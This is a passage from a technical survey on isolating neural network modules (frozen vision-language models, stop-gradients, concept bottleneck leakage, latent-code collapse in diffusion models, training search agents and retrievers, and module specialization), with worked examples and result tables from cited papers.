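The frozen VLM handled noisy camera images much better than the updated one (81.9% against 57.4%), but the updated one did better when objects had moved (86.7% against 78.0%). This fits the idea that freezing preserves general visual features and that updating the VLM teaches it about positions and movements. In a separate comparison, where the VLM also learned to describe actions in words, Xia and colleagues got better results when they let the action loss reach the VLM.

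Updating the VLM can also help a robot follow instructions. In *When to Switch* (2026), updating it raised average success on the simulated benchmark VLABench from 33.0% with a frozen VLM to 38.9%, and the largest gains were on tests of new instructions and textures. Training took 96 hours instead of 36 and needed 40 gigabytes of memory per GPU instead of 18, so the researchers kept the VLM frozen in their main experiments.

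### Removing part of the gradient

*AEGIS* (Singh, 2026) proposes removing only the part of the expert's gradient that would push the VLM away from its original behavior, instead of blocking the whole gradient. Before robot training, the method records the mean and variance of each layer's features on 3,000 visual questions. During training, it computes a second gradient that would move the features back toward those statistics. If the expert's gradient opposes this second gradient in a layer, the method subtracts the opposing part.

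Suppose the expert's gradient for a layer is (3, −1) and the restoring gradient is (0, 2). Their second components have opposite signs, so the method removes the expert's second component and uses (3, 0). A stop-gradient would use (0, 0). If the expert's gradient were (3, 1), the two would not conflict, and the method would leave it unchanged.

After 1,500 training steps without any image-and-text data, accuracy on a set of visual questions was:

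| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original VLM | 60.15% |
| AEGIS | 60.23% |
| Stop-gradient with action tokens | 59.61% |
| LoRA | 59.32% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.36% |

The stop-gradient model lost only about half a point, so AEGIS could prevent little further loss. The comparison is also uneven, because the stop-gradient model's VLM trained at a quarter of AEGIS's learning rate. AEGIS adds about 40% to training time because each step needs a second backward pass.

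The expert's loss fell about as fast with AEGIS as with ordinary fine-tuning, but Singh did not test whether the resulting model could carry out tasks on a real or simulated robot. Such a test would be useful because, in the driving experiment, two models with nearly equal errors on recorded drives differed by 0.103 in route progress once they controlled the car.

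## Interfaces restricted to concepts, tokens or latent codes

A restricted interface limits the values that one module can pass to the next. For example, if the interface carries only a fixed list of yes-or-no answers, two inputs with the same answers must produce the same output, however the modules were trained. Freezing and stop-gradients don't limit these values, so the downstream module can use any information they contain.

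### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits an image classifier into two modules. The first predicts concepts that people named in advance, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and the second predicts a label from those concepts alone. A user can correct a concept and see how the label changes.

They tested the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten graded concepts. The X-ray task is to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. All birds of a species have the same concept labels, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them.

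Let x be the image, c the true concepts and y the true label. The first module, g, predicts the concepts, and the second, f, predicts the label. L_C and L_Y measure the errors in each. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two modules:

| Training | Loss for g | Loss for f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), after which g stays fixed | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
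| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) | The same |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts, although it receives predicted ones at test time. In sequential training, f learns from the predictions of a frozen g. The label loss changes g only in joint training, where λ sets the weight of the concept loss.

| Model | Bird species correct | Bird concepts correct | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
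|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard, without concepts | 82.5% | – | 0.441 | – |

The knee errors are root-mean-square errors. The bottleneck did not increase the error on the X-rays. On birds, it raised the error by about 2 points with joint training and 6 to 7 points with the other two methods.

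The restriction can also improve accuracy when backgrounds change. In another experiment, each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. The standard model's accuracy was 37.3%, while the independent and joint models reached 51.8%. A background that identifies a species is less useful for predicting wing color, because many species share the same wing color.

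On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model had the lowest error, probably because its second module was trained on true concepts.

### How much an interface can carry

A yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit, so 112 of them carry at most 112 bits. Identifying one of 200 species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Even a strictly binary interface therefore has capacity for more than 14 times the information needed to identify the species.

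The sequential and joint bird models have a much wider interface because they pass on 112 logits, the unrounded scores from which a classifier computes probabilities. If each logit is a 16-bit number, the interface can carry up to 112 × 16 = 1,792 bits.

Concepts can also carry a hidden message while staying mostly accurate. Suppose the second module receives three binary concepts and checks only whether the first differs from the third and whether the second differs from the third. These checks give it two bits. Changing the first concept flips only the first bit, changing the second flips only the second bit, and changing the third flips both. The first module can therefore send any two-bit message by changing at most one concept from its true value.

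Larger versions of this scheme, based on Hamming codes, can send six bits by changing at most one of 63 concepts, or five bits by changing at most one of 31. Together, the two codes would send 11 bits, enough to identify the species, using 94 of the 112 bird concepts and introducing at most two errors. The joint model of Koh and colleagues made about 3.5 concept errors per photograph. Nothing indicates that it learned such a code, but its average concept accuracy of 96.9% does not rule this out.

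A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry just under 15 bits, so eight tokens can carry more than all 112 binary concepts. Text still carries far less information than a model's internal features can. One internal vector in Phi-4-Multimodal has 3,072 numbers, which can hold 49,152 bits at 16 bits each. People can also read text, but even a short sentence can carry plenty of information that its ordinary meaning does not convey.

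### How concepts leak

Leakage is information that an interface carries but isn't meant to. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that has only the concepts "fur" and "tail" to tell cats from dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts are useless here. But the first module can assign a slightly higher probability to fur for cats and to tail for dogs, and the second module can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two probabilities.

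This trick barely raises the concept loss. Suppose the first module would otherwise give both concepts a probability of 0.95. Lowering one to 0.90 adds ln(0.95/0.90) ≈ 0.05 to the concept loss, but can cut the label loss from ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to almost zero. Joint training with λ = 1 therefore strongly favors the trick, even though both concepts remain correct.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by giving X-ray models only one concept at a time. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the true value of the same concept:

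| Model | Average error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept worked almost as well as all ten, so the number meant to describe one feature of the knee must have carried much more information. Margeloiu and colleagues considered the sequential and independent models similar to the oracle, and reasoned that when the first module is trained without the label, nothing in its training rewards encoding the label.

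Sequential models can leak even without that incentive. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a module to recognize handwritten fours and fives using images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second module to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first module's two output probabilities. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so the second module should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

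The extra information comes from the first module's confidence. An image that looks a little like a four gets a higher probability of being a four than one that looks nothing like it, so the probabilities contain information about the shape of every digit, which the second module learns to use. The first module never received a gradient from the odd-or-even task, so freezing it or putting a stop-gradient after it cannot prevent this kind of leakage.

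The amount also depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task where the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, a sequential model reached 95.9%. Squeezing the first module's outputs into the range from 0 to 1 lowered this to 89.5%.

Independent training avoids much of the problem because the second module is trained only on true concepts, so it never learns to decode the first module's confidence. Joint training is the riskiest because it can train the first module to encode extra information in its outputs and the second module to decode it.

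Leakage makes corrections less useful because a user who sets the probability of fur to 1 also erases any other information encoded in that probability. Havasi and colleagues found that sequential and joint models could still choose the wrong label after receiving the true value of every concept.

### Whether binary concepts prevent leakage

A soft bottleneck passes each concept as a probability or logit, while a hard bottleneck rounds it to yes or no, which removes the first module's confidence from the interface. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested both on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the label. The soft bottleneck still predicted the label with high accuracy, while the hard one fell to about 50%, as it should with unrelated concepts.

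A hard bottleneck need not be much less accurate on a real task. Havasi and colleagues reported these results on the bird data:

| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

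The last model predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, so it can learn, for example, that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. It scored within a point of the best soft model and predicted the concepts far more reliably. Part of the hard models' advantage over the independent and sequential soft models may come from their second module, which had two layers instead of one.

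The joint model with λ = 0.01 almost never predicted every concept correctly, but it identified the correct species in 82.1% of photographs. Havasi and colleagues take this as evidence of leakage, though it is not conclusive, because a good classifier could tolerate a few wrong concepts out of 112. The failed corrections are stronger evidence.

Hard concepts do not ensure that a decision depends on what the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and treated the side on which each image fell as a "concept". They then used these meaningless concepts to tell odd digits from even ones:

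| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Chance is 50%. Each answer reveals only which side of a boundary an image is on, but many answers together locate the image fairly well. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise warns that hard bottlenecks can leak information through irrelevant concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows mathematically that if a linear classifier can separate image features into the right classes, random concepts preserve that separation with high probability once their number is proportional to the number of features. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a long list of concepts explains the label.

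Hard concepts give the most protection when the modules also train independently. Joint training through a straight-through estimator would again train the first module to encode extra information in its yes-or-no answers.

### Measuring leakage

Several measures use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the number of bits that a reveals about b. *Concept-task leakage* is the information that a predicted concept gives about the label minus the information that the true concept gives, averaged over concepts. *Interconcept leakage* is the same difference, computed for the information that two concepts give about each other.

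Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the example. The true value of "fur" is always yes, so it gives 0 bits about the label. The predicted probability of fur is 0.95 for cats and 0.90 for dogs, so it gives 1 bit, and the concept-task leakage is 1 bit. The interconcept leakage is also 1 bit, because the probability for fur reveals the probability for tail.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both measures for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage. Two designs that represent concepts in richer ways, CEM and ProbCBM, scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but this low score is not reassuring because ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

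These averages can also miss information that is spread over several concepts. Suppose two predicted concepts are each a fair coin flip, and the label is "cat" when they match and "dog" when they differ. Neither concept alone gives any information about the label or the other concept, so both measures are zero, even though the two concepts together determine the label.

Measures of the whole interface can avoid this problem. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses I(y; ĉ | c), the information the soft concepts ĉ add about the label y once the hard concepts c are known. But if c is the model's own rounded output, this measure is zero for every hard bottleneck, even one whose yes-or-no answers form a code. Comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones would reveal such a code.

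*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes that comparison by training two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from predicted concepts and one from true ones. It measures leakage as how much better the first classifier performs than the second. But linear classifiers could not decode the message in the two coin flips. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also found that the choice of classifier affects how stable their estimates are. They tested their measure mainly on artificial data, where they could control the true amount of leakage.

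A leakage measure can also be used in training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a loss based on the square of concept-task leakage, which discourages a predicted concept from carrying either more or less information about the label than the true concept does. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information that concepts retain about the image while preserving what they reveal about the label. It reports less leakage and higher label accuracy across six kinds of model and three datasets. A penalty on a leakage measure can reduce only the leakage that the measure detects, so a separate test is still necessary.

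### When the concepts leave something out

Leakage is more likely when the named concepts do not fully describe the task, as *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small example with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least two of them are. Any two concepts determine the label when they agree, but a model given only those two has to guess when they differ, so its accuracy should be at most 75%. Jointly trained models with only two concepts exceeded 90%, because the concepts' soft values also carried information about the third.

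An engineer can add the missing information openly. Havasi and colleagues added a side-channel of extra yes-or-no values that have no names and that the model learns from data. The model can make predictions with or without it. They also define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the fraction of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. If the concepts give 6 bits and the concepts and image together give 7.5, C is 0.8. A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts give.

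Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model named the species correctly in 47.6% of photographs. A model with the same concepts and 500 unnamed values reached 73.3%, with almost equal concept accuracy. Corrections to its concepts remained effective because training penalized wrong labels when all the named concepts were set to their true values.

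The leaky model also seemed to use the named concepts normally. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two independent models that started from different random weights. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched.

This is a good argument for leakage when the aim is an accurate classifier that accepts corrections, but a much weaker one when the aim is to know what information passes from one module to another. The leaky model's extra 26 points came through 500 numbers that nobody can interpret, and the five largest weights show little about the combined effect of the rest.

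### Latent codes in image generators

The values in a latent code have no assigned meanings, so the code limits only how much information can pass through it. Many image generators use latent codes to save computation. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder reconstructs the image. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new latents, which the decoder turns into pictures. In *SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 color values, and its latent has 8,192 numbers, 24 times fewer.

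Engineers usually train the autoencoder first, then freeze it while training the diffusion model. The autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct images without feedback on whether its latents are easy to generate. Joint training would supply that feedback, but the encoder could then make latents easy to generate by making them nearly identical.

The diffusion model receives a mixture of a latent and noise and learns to predict the difference between the two, much like the action expert in a VLA. Suppose a latent is a single number, equal to s for half the images and −s for the rest. When the mixture is all noise, it contains no information about the latent, so the model's best prediction of the latent is 0, with a squared error of s². Shrinking s from 1 to 0.1 cuts this error from 1 to 0.01, although the diffusion model has learned nothing. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (Wang and Zhang,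 2025) shows more generally that the diffusion loss includes the variance of the latents that could have produced a given mixture, so its gradient pushes the encoder to reduce that variance.

Zhang and colleagues observed this collapse. Their jointly trained diffusion model predicted latents almost perfectly, but the decoder could not recover the original images from them. To prevent this, they added a loss that compares the original image with the image decoded from the diffusion model's estimate of the clean latent. Collapsed latents are easy to predict but decode to the wrong image, so they no longer give a low total loss.

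They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. Each row adds one change to the row above:

| Version | Diffusion loss stopped before the encoder | Diffusion loss trains the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, both parts training at once | 14.21 | 33.95 |
| With the pixel loss | 11.65 | 5.79 |
| With a newer architecture | 7.52 | 3.66 |
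| With features aligned to a pretrained vision model | 3.47 | 1.69 |

The usual frozen autoencoder had an FID of 13.02. In the basic version, letting the diffusion loss reach the encoder more than doubled the FID. With the pixel loss added, the same gradient cut the FID by about half in every row. The benefit of blocking the gradient depended on whether another loss kept the latents informative.

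An earlier method, REPA-E, sends an alignment loss back through the diffusion model to the encoder, according to Zhang and colleagues. This loss rewards features that resemble those of a pretrained vision model. Wang and Zhang report that REPA-E blocks the diffusion loss from reaching the autoencoder. They object that this prevents collapse only by giving up the feedback that joint training was supposed to provide.

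Wang and Zhang tried a narrower stop-gradient. The latent appears twice in the diffusion loss, in the mixture the model receives and in the target it must predict. Blocking only the gradient through the target removed the direct pressure to reduce variance, but the latents still collapsed, though more slowly, because the loss could still change the encoder through the mixture. Training became stable when they also had the model predict the clean latent instead of the difference between latent and noise.

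Joint training of latent codes for text also needs a loss that prevents collapse. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) compares two such losses for a decoder that receives slightly noisy latents. Requiring the decoder to recover the exact tokens forces all the latents far apart. A squared-error loss requires less separation, and in the paper's experiments it was essential for learning a robust code.

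## Separately trained tools and retrievers

A latent code is useful only to a decoder trained to read it, but text lets a model work with tools that other people trained or programmed separately. The model writes a search query, a calculation or a question for another model. A program sends it to the tool and adds the reply to the model's input, and the model continues. A short text can carry more than its plain meaning, but no gradient passes back through the call, and the tool's weights stay fixed.

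*Search-R1* (2025) trains a language model to alternate between reasoning and searching before it answers. The retriever, which picks the documents, does not change. This kind of training can also leave the retrieved text out of the loss, so that the model learns only from text it generated.

### How reward trains the caller

The model that makes the calls can still learn from reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let π(c) be the probability that the model writes the call c, and R(c) the average reward that follows. The expected reward is the sum of π(c)·R(c) over all possible calls. The tool's replies affect R(c), but training changes only π. Since ∇π(c) = π(c)·∇log π(c), the gradient of the expected reward is:

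Σ R(c)·∇π(c) = Σ π(c)·R(c)·∇log π(c) = E[R·∇log π(c)]

This is called the policy gradient. A program estimates it by letting the model make some calls and recording the rewards, then makes the better-rewarded calls more likely. The tool enters the formula only through the number R, so its inner workings don't need to be known.

Suppose the question is who was president of France when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the search engine matches keywords. Query A repeats the whole question and leads to a correct answer 20% of the time. Query B, "French president 1889", does so 80% of the time. The model has one weight θ and chooses B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, p is 0.5, and ∇log π is 1 − p = 0.5 for B and −p = −0.5 for A. The policy gradient is:

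0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.15

A step of size 1 raises θ to 0.15 and p to 0.54. After many steps the model almost always writes B, and its success rate approaches 80%.

If the engine is then replaced with one built for full questions, A might succeed 90% of the time and B 30%. A model that chooses evenly between A and B would do better with the new engine (60% success against 50%). But the trained model would still write B, so its success rate would drop from 80% to 30%.

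The policy gradient reinforces any call that earns more reward, whether the call uses the tool as intended or exploits a bug. A trained caller can therefore learn new uses for a fixed tool, just as a trainable encoder can steer a frozen language model through its inputs.

### What callers learn about their tools

*DeepRetrieval* (2025) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to write queries suited to the search engine it used. For searches of scientific literature, this included combining terms precisely with operators such as AND and OR.

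The quality of the tool also affects how often the model calls it. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents, language models that decide when to search and what to search for. An agent trained with a search engine that returned random noise learned to avoid searching. One trained with BM25, a keyword method, searched often but inefficiently. Retrievers that compare texts by meaning made learning more stable.

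A model can also stop using a tool that would help it. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a question-answering system in which reinforcement learning trained the model that did the searching. Between steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%. The share that ended with an answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%, but the share with a correct answer fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. If only finished runs could be correct, accuracy among them fell from about 52% to 22%. One possible explanation is that runs were easier to finish without searching.

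The model did not start searching again. By step 500 accuracy had fallen to 19.2%, and the trained system made no searches in 20,000 test runs. The policy gradient helps explain why, since a call the model never tries earns no reward and cannot become more likely. Testing the search engine alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Testing and swapping a tool

A tool that nobody retrains or updates stays the same however long the caller trains, so engineers can test it separately. They can give a calculator sums with known answers, or measure how often a retriever places a needed document among its top five results.

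These tests are informative only if they use the kind of calls the tool will receive. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers by plugging each into the same search agent. With LLM-Embedder and SCARLet, which other groups had trained for systems that search only once, the agent averaged 39.8 and 40.7 on seven question-answering tests. With the general-purpose retriever E5, it averaged 41.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the queries an agent writes differ from users' questions. A fairer test would use queries recorded from the agent, and engineers would have to repeat it as those queries change.

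The best tool for one caller may not be the best for another. REPLUG adds retrieval to an existing language model, and one version trains the retriever on the language model's preferences. A REPLUG retriever scored slightly higher than the E5 retriever with the agent SimpleDeepSearcher (37.7 against 37.2), but slightly lower with another agent, R1-Searcher (40.8 against 41.7).

In practice, swapping search engines usually does less harm than in the Eiffel Tower example. Jin and colleagues found that trained agents generally still worked with a different engine, and that a stronger engine improved their results. An agent that writes queries in ordinary language probably depends less on any one engine than one that has learned special operators.

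Changing the documents a retriever searches can also affect performance. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained a language model and a retriever together. In one comparison, they first trained two versions on Wikipedia text, one retrieving from Wikipedia and the other from general web pages. Both versions then retrieved from Wikipedia during fine-tuning and testing. With 64 fine-tuning examples, the version that switched averaged 39.8 on three tests, while the other averaged 42.4. When the initial training text came from the web instead, switching lowered the average by only 0.1 points. The researchers think the larger gap arose because web pages were less relevant to the Wikipedia text, so the language model learned less about using them.

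### Ways to train a retriever

Many systems leave the retriever frozen. DeepMind's RETRO trains a language model from the start to use passages from a frozen retriever, and the basic version of REPLUG combines a language model and a retriever without training either. Choosing documents is a discrete step with no gradient, so engineers who want to train the retriever for its role in the system need a workaround.

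Izacard and colleagues use the language model to create training targets for the retriever. Suppose the language model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after reading one document and 0.2 after reading another. Dividing by the sum, 0.8, gives targets of 0.75 and 0.25, and they train the retriever to score the documents in those proportions. Two of their other methods use a stop-gradient on the language model's side so that the retriever's loss updates only the retriever. *RA-DIT* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses similar targets but trains the retriever and the language model in separate steps.

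*CLaRa* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the choice of documents. *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a ranker, a language model that chooses five of the 50 passages a frozen retriever found.

Liu and colleagues alternate between training the agent with the retriever frozen and training the retriever on the agent's queries. A passage counts as a good result only if it is relevant and the agent goes on to answer correctly. Each module therefore adapts to the other even though no gradient passes between them. To insulate a tool from its caller, engineers need to keep the caller's results out of the tool's training as well as block gradients.

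### What a frozen retriever costs

The comparisons below change the retriever or ranker and keep the language model's size and the tests the same:

| Comparison | Score | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izacard and colleagues, 64 examples | Average of three tests | 41.1 | 44.1 |
| Izacard and colleagues, 1,024 examples | Average of three tests | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | Average of six tests | 56.6 | 57.0 |
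| He and colleagues, ordinary search results | Word overlap on HotpotQA | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| He and colleagues, correct documents added | Word overlap on HotpotQA | 52.5 | 70.9 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter agent | Word overlap, seven tests | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter agent | Word overlap, seven tests | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, their own agent | Exact answers, seven tests | 41.7 | 45.0 |
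| Liu and colleagues, R1-Searcher | Exact answers, seven tests | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, SimpleDeepSearcher | Exact answers, seven tests | 37.2 | 39.4 |

The trained version did better every time, usually by less than four points, but averages can hide larger effects. With 1,024 examples, freezing the retriever in *Atlas* lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 47.0% to 38.0%. Scores on fact checking and dialogue fell by less than a point. Freezing also mattered less during the first stage of training. Models whose retriever was frozen in that stage averaged 51.1 after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, while those with a trained retriever averaged between 49.6 and 51.4, depending on the training method.

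The 18-point gain in *CLaRa* should be interpreted cautiously. He and colleagues compared frozen and trained versions of a module that converts questions into vectors and uses them to choose five of 20 documents. The module started as a copy of one for compressing documents, so the frozen version had never been trained for this job. The gain was also this large only when the researchers made sure that the correct documents were among the 20. With ordinary search results it was 3.4 points, probably because the frozen first-stage retriever had often missed a document that the trained module would have chosen.

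Liu and colleagues found the largest gain, 3.3 points, with their own agent, which had been trained with an earlier version of the new retriever. The gain was about two points with the other two agents, so roughly one of the 3.3 points may come from the agent and retriever adapting to each other. A second round of alternating training helped, but a third did not.

Choosing a better frozen retriever can matter more than training one. In a test without fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues found that a 65-billion-parameter language model averaged 47.5 with the retriever Contriever and 53.4 with a stronger one, DRAGON+. Training DRAGON+ to suit the language model added only 0.4 to 0.6 points, depending on which tests were included. RA-DIT's 8.9-point lead over REPLUG without examples in the prompt also reflects fine-tuning of the language model, so it does not measure how much freezing the retriever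 lowers performance.

Training the caller can matter even more. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model that retrieved documents once, with no further training, scored 36.5. After reinforcement learning with repeated searches and a frozen retriever, it scored 54.6. Adding a frozen ranker raised the score to 55.3, and training the ranker raised it to 56.8. Some of the 18-point improvement may come from better answers rather than better queries. *s3* (2025) criticizes *Search-R1* for mixing the two. It trains only the searching model and leaves the answering model unchanged, so the answering model can be a commercial one whose weights are unavailable.

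Zeng and colleagues found that training the ranker helped only when it had its own reward. When they rewarded it only for the agent's final answer, the system scored 55.2, no better than with the frozen ranker. Rewarding it for placing passages that contain the answer near the top gave 56.0, and both rewards together gave 56.8. Using one set of weights for both the agent and the ranker lowered the score to 55.9, which the researchers attribute to conflicting gradients. These differences are small enough that repeated training runs might change their order. The frozen ranker had also been trained differently beforehand, so the comparison with it is less clean than the others.

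### Rebuilding the index

As with the embedding models described earlier, any change to a retriever's document encoder means rebuilding the index, the stored document vectors that the retriever searches. Training a retriever can therefore take a lot of compute.

Izacard and colleagues estimate the computation needed to rebuild the index by counting how many documents pass through each model. One unit is the computation needed to pass one document through the language model. A training step takes about 4 units per document, including the backward pass, so 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step and 20 documents per example take 4 × 64 × 20 × 1,000 = 5.12 million units. The retriever is about 1/25 the size of the language model, so rebuilding an index of 37 million Wikipedia passages takes about 1.48 million units. Doing so every 1,000 steps adds roughly 30% to the computation used for training.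 For the 350 million web passages that *Atlas* also used, the same calculation gives an extra 270%.

Rebuilding the index takes more compute relative to fine-tuning when there is little training data. Fine-tuning on 64 examples took 50 steps of 32 examples each, or about 128,000 units if each example again used 20 documents. Rebuilding the Wikipedia index once would take more than 11 times as much compute as all of this fine-tuning.

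Engineers can avoid rebuilding the index by freezing the retriever's document encoder and training only its query encoder. In *Atlas*, this scored 45.7 with 64 examples, compared with 44.1 for training both encoders, and 51.0 with 1,024 examples, compared with 51.7. Lin and colleagues found a clearer advantage. With ordinary text as the training data, training only the query encoder averaged 56.6, while training both encoders averaged 54.0, which was worse than leaving the retriever unchanged.

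## Whether a protected module specializes

A module specializes in the strict sense if it does only one identifiable job, which a barrier may or may not cause. The natural comparison is with modules trained together without a barrier or assigned roles.

### Modules that divide the work themselves

On a real task, nobody knows the right division of labor, so it is hard to tell whether modules have found it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example has two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The correct output is:

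y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

Each rule has its own α and β. If they are 2 and 1 for one rule and 1 and −1 for another, the inputs 3 and 4 should give 10 under the first rule and −1 under the second. A system with as many modules as rules could solve the task by giving each module its own rule.

| System | What decides how much each module contributes |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because there is only one large network |
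| Modular | Scores that the modules learn to compute from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned function of the rule label alone |
| GT-Modular | A fixed assignment of one module to each rule |

Mittal and colleagues measured two ways a division of labor can fail. In collapse, some modules do little or nothing. One measure of this is 1 − R·p, where p is the least-used module's share of the work. In poor specialization, which module is active depends only loosely on the rule. One measure of this is 1 − I(m; r)/log₂R, where I(m; r) is the mutual information between module and rule in bits. Zero is the best score on both measures.

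Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two, and the fourth is never active. The collapse score is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the specialization score is 0.25, which is fairly good. If all four modules contributed equally to every rule, the collapse score would be 0 and the specialization score would be 1. A system therefore needs low scores on both measures.

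Across about 20,000 trained models with 2 to 32 rules, the fixed assignment usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The Modular system beat the Monolithic one only slightly. Its modules specialized more than modules activated at random, but much less than those under the fixed assignment, and both collapse and poor specialization worsened as the number of rules grew. The Modular system could have represented the fixed assignment exactly, but training did not find that solution. Modular-op also did not match the fixed assignment, even though it chose modules using only the rule label.

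With only a few rules, the Monolithic system did about as well as the others and sometimes better. A loss on the final output rewards specialization only as much as it improves that output. The experiment also favored the modular systems, because it supplied unlimited data and exactly as many modules as rules.

### Making modules compete

An extra loss can reward a clear division of labor directly. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a 512-neuron layer of an image classifier into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays active, so the classification loss updates only that group within the layer. The added loss is:

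average of H(q) − H(average of q)

Here q is the set of probabilities of choosing each group for one image, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The loss is low when the choice is clear for each image but all groups are in use across images. With two groups, if half the images favor one group with probability 0.9 and the other half favor the other group with the same probability, the loss is 0.33 − 0.69, or about −0.37. If every image favors the same group with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.33 − 0.33 = 0. It is also 0 if no image favors either group.

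This loss does not use the images' labels, but the groups still learned to respond to different kinds of object, such as dogs or vehicles. On 100 categories of photographs, the mutual information between an image's category and its active group was 0.649, out of a maximum of 1.386 for four groups. It was 0.036 in an ordinary network and 0.049 with a method that discourages connections between groups, so discouraging those connections did little to make the groups specialize. Accuracy was 57.8% with this loss and 58.8% in the ordinary network.

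In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept all four groups active during training and added the same loss. Different groups still responded most strongly to different categories, but the groups worked poorly when used one at a time. A group can therefore respond most strongly to dogs without being able to recognize them by itself.

The main experiments used small image classifiers and divided only one to three layers, so they do not show that the method would give clear roles to modules throughout a large network.

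### Choosing which data update which parameters

Gradient routing lets an engineer assign the roles. In the method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, each training example comes with a mask m. The mask is 1 where the example's gradient may pass and 0 where it may not. A layer with output h then computes:

m·h + (1 − m)·sg(h)

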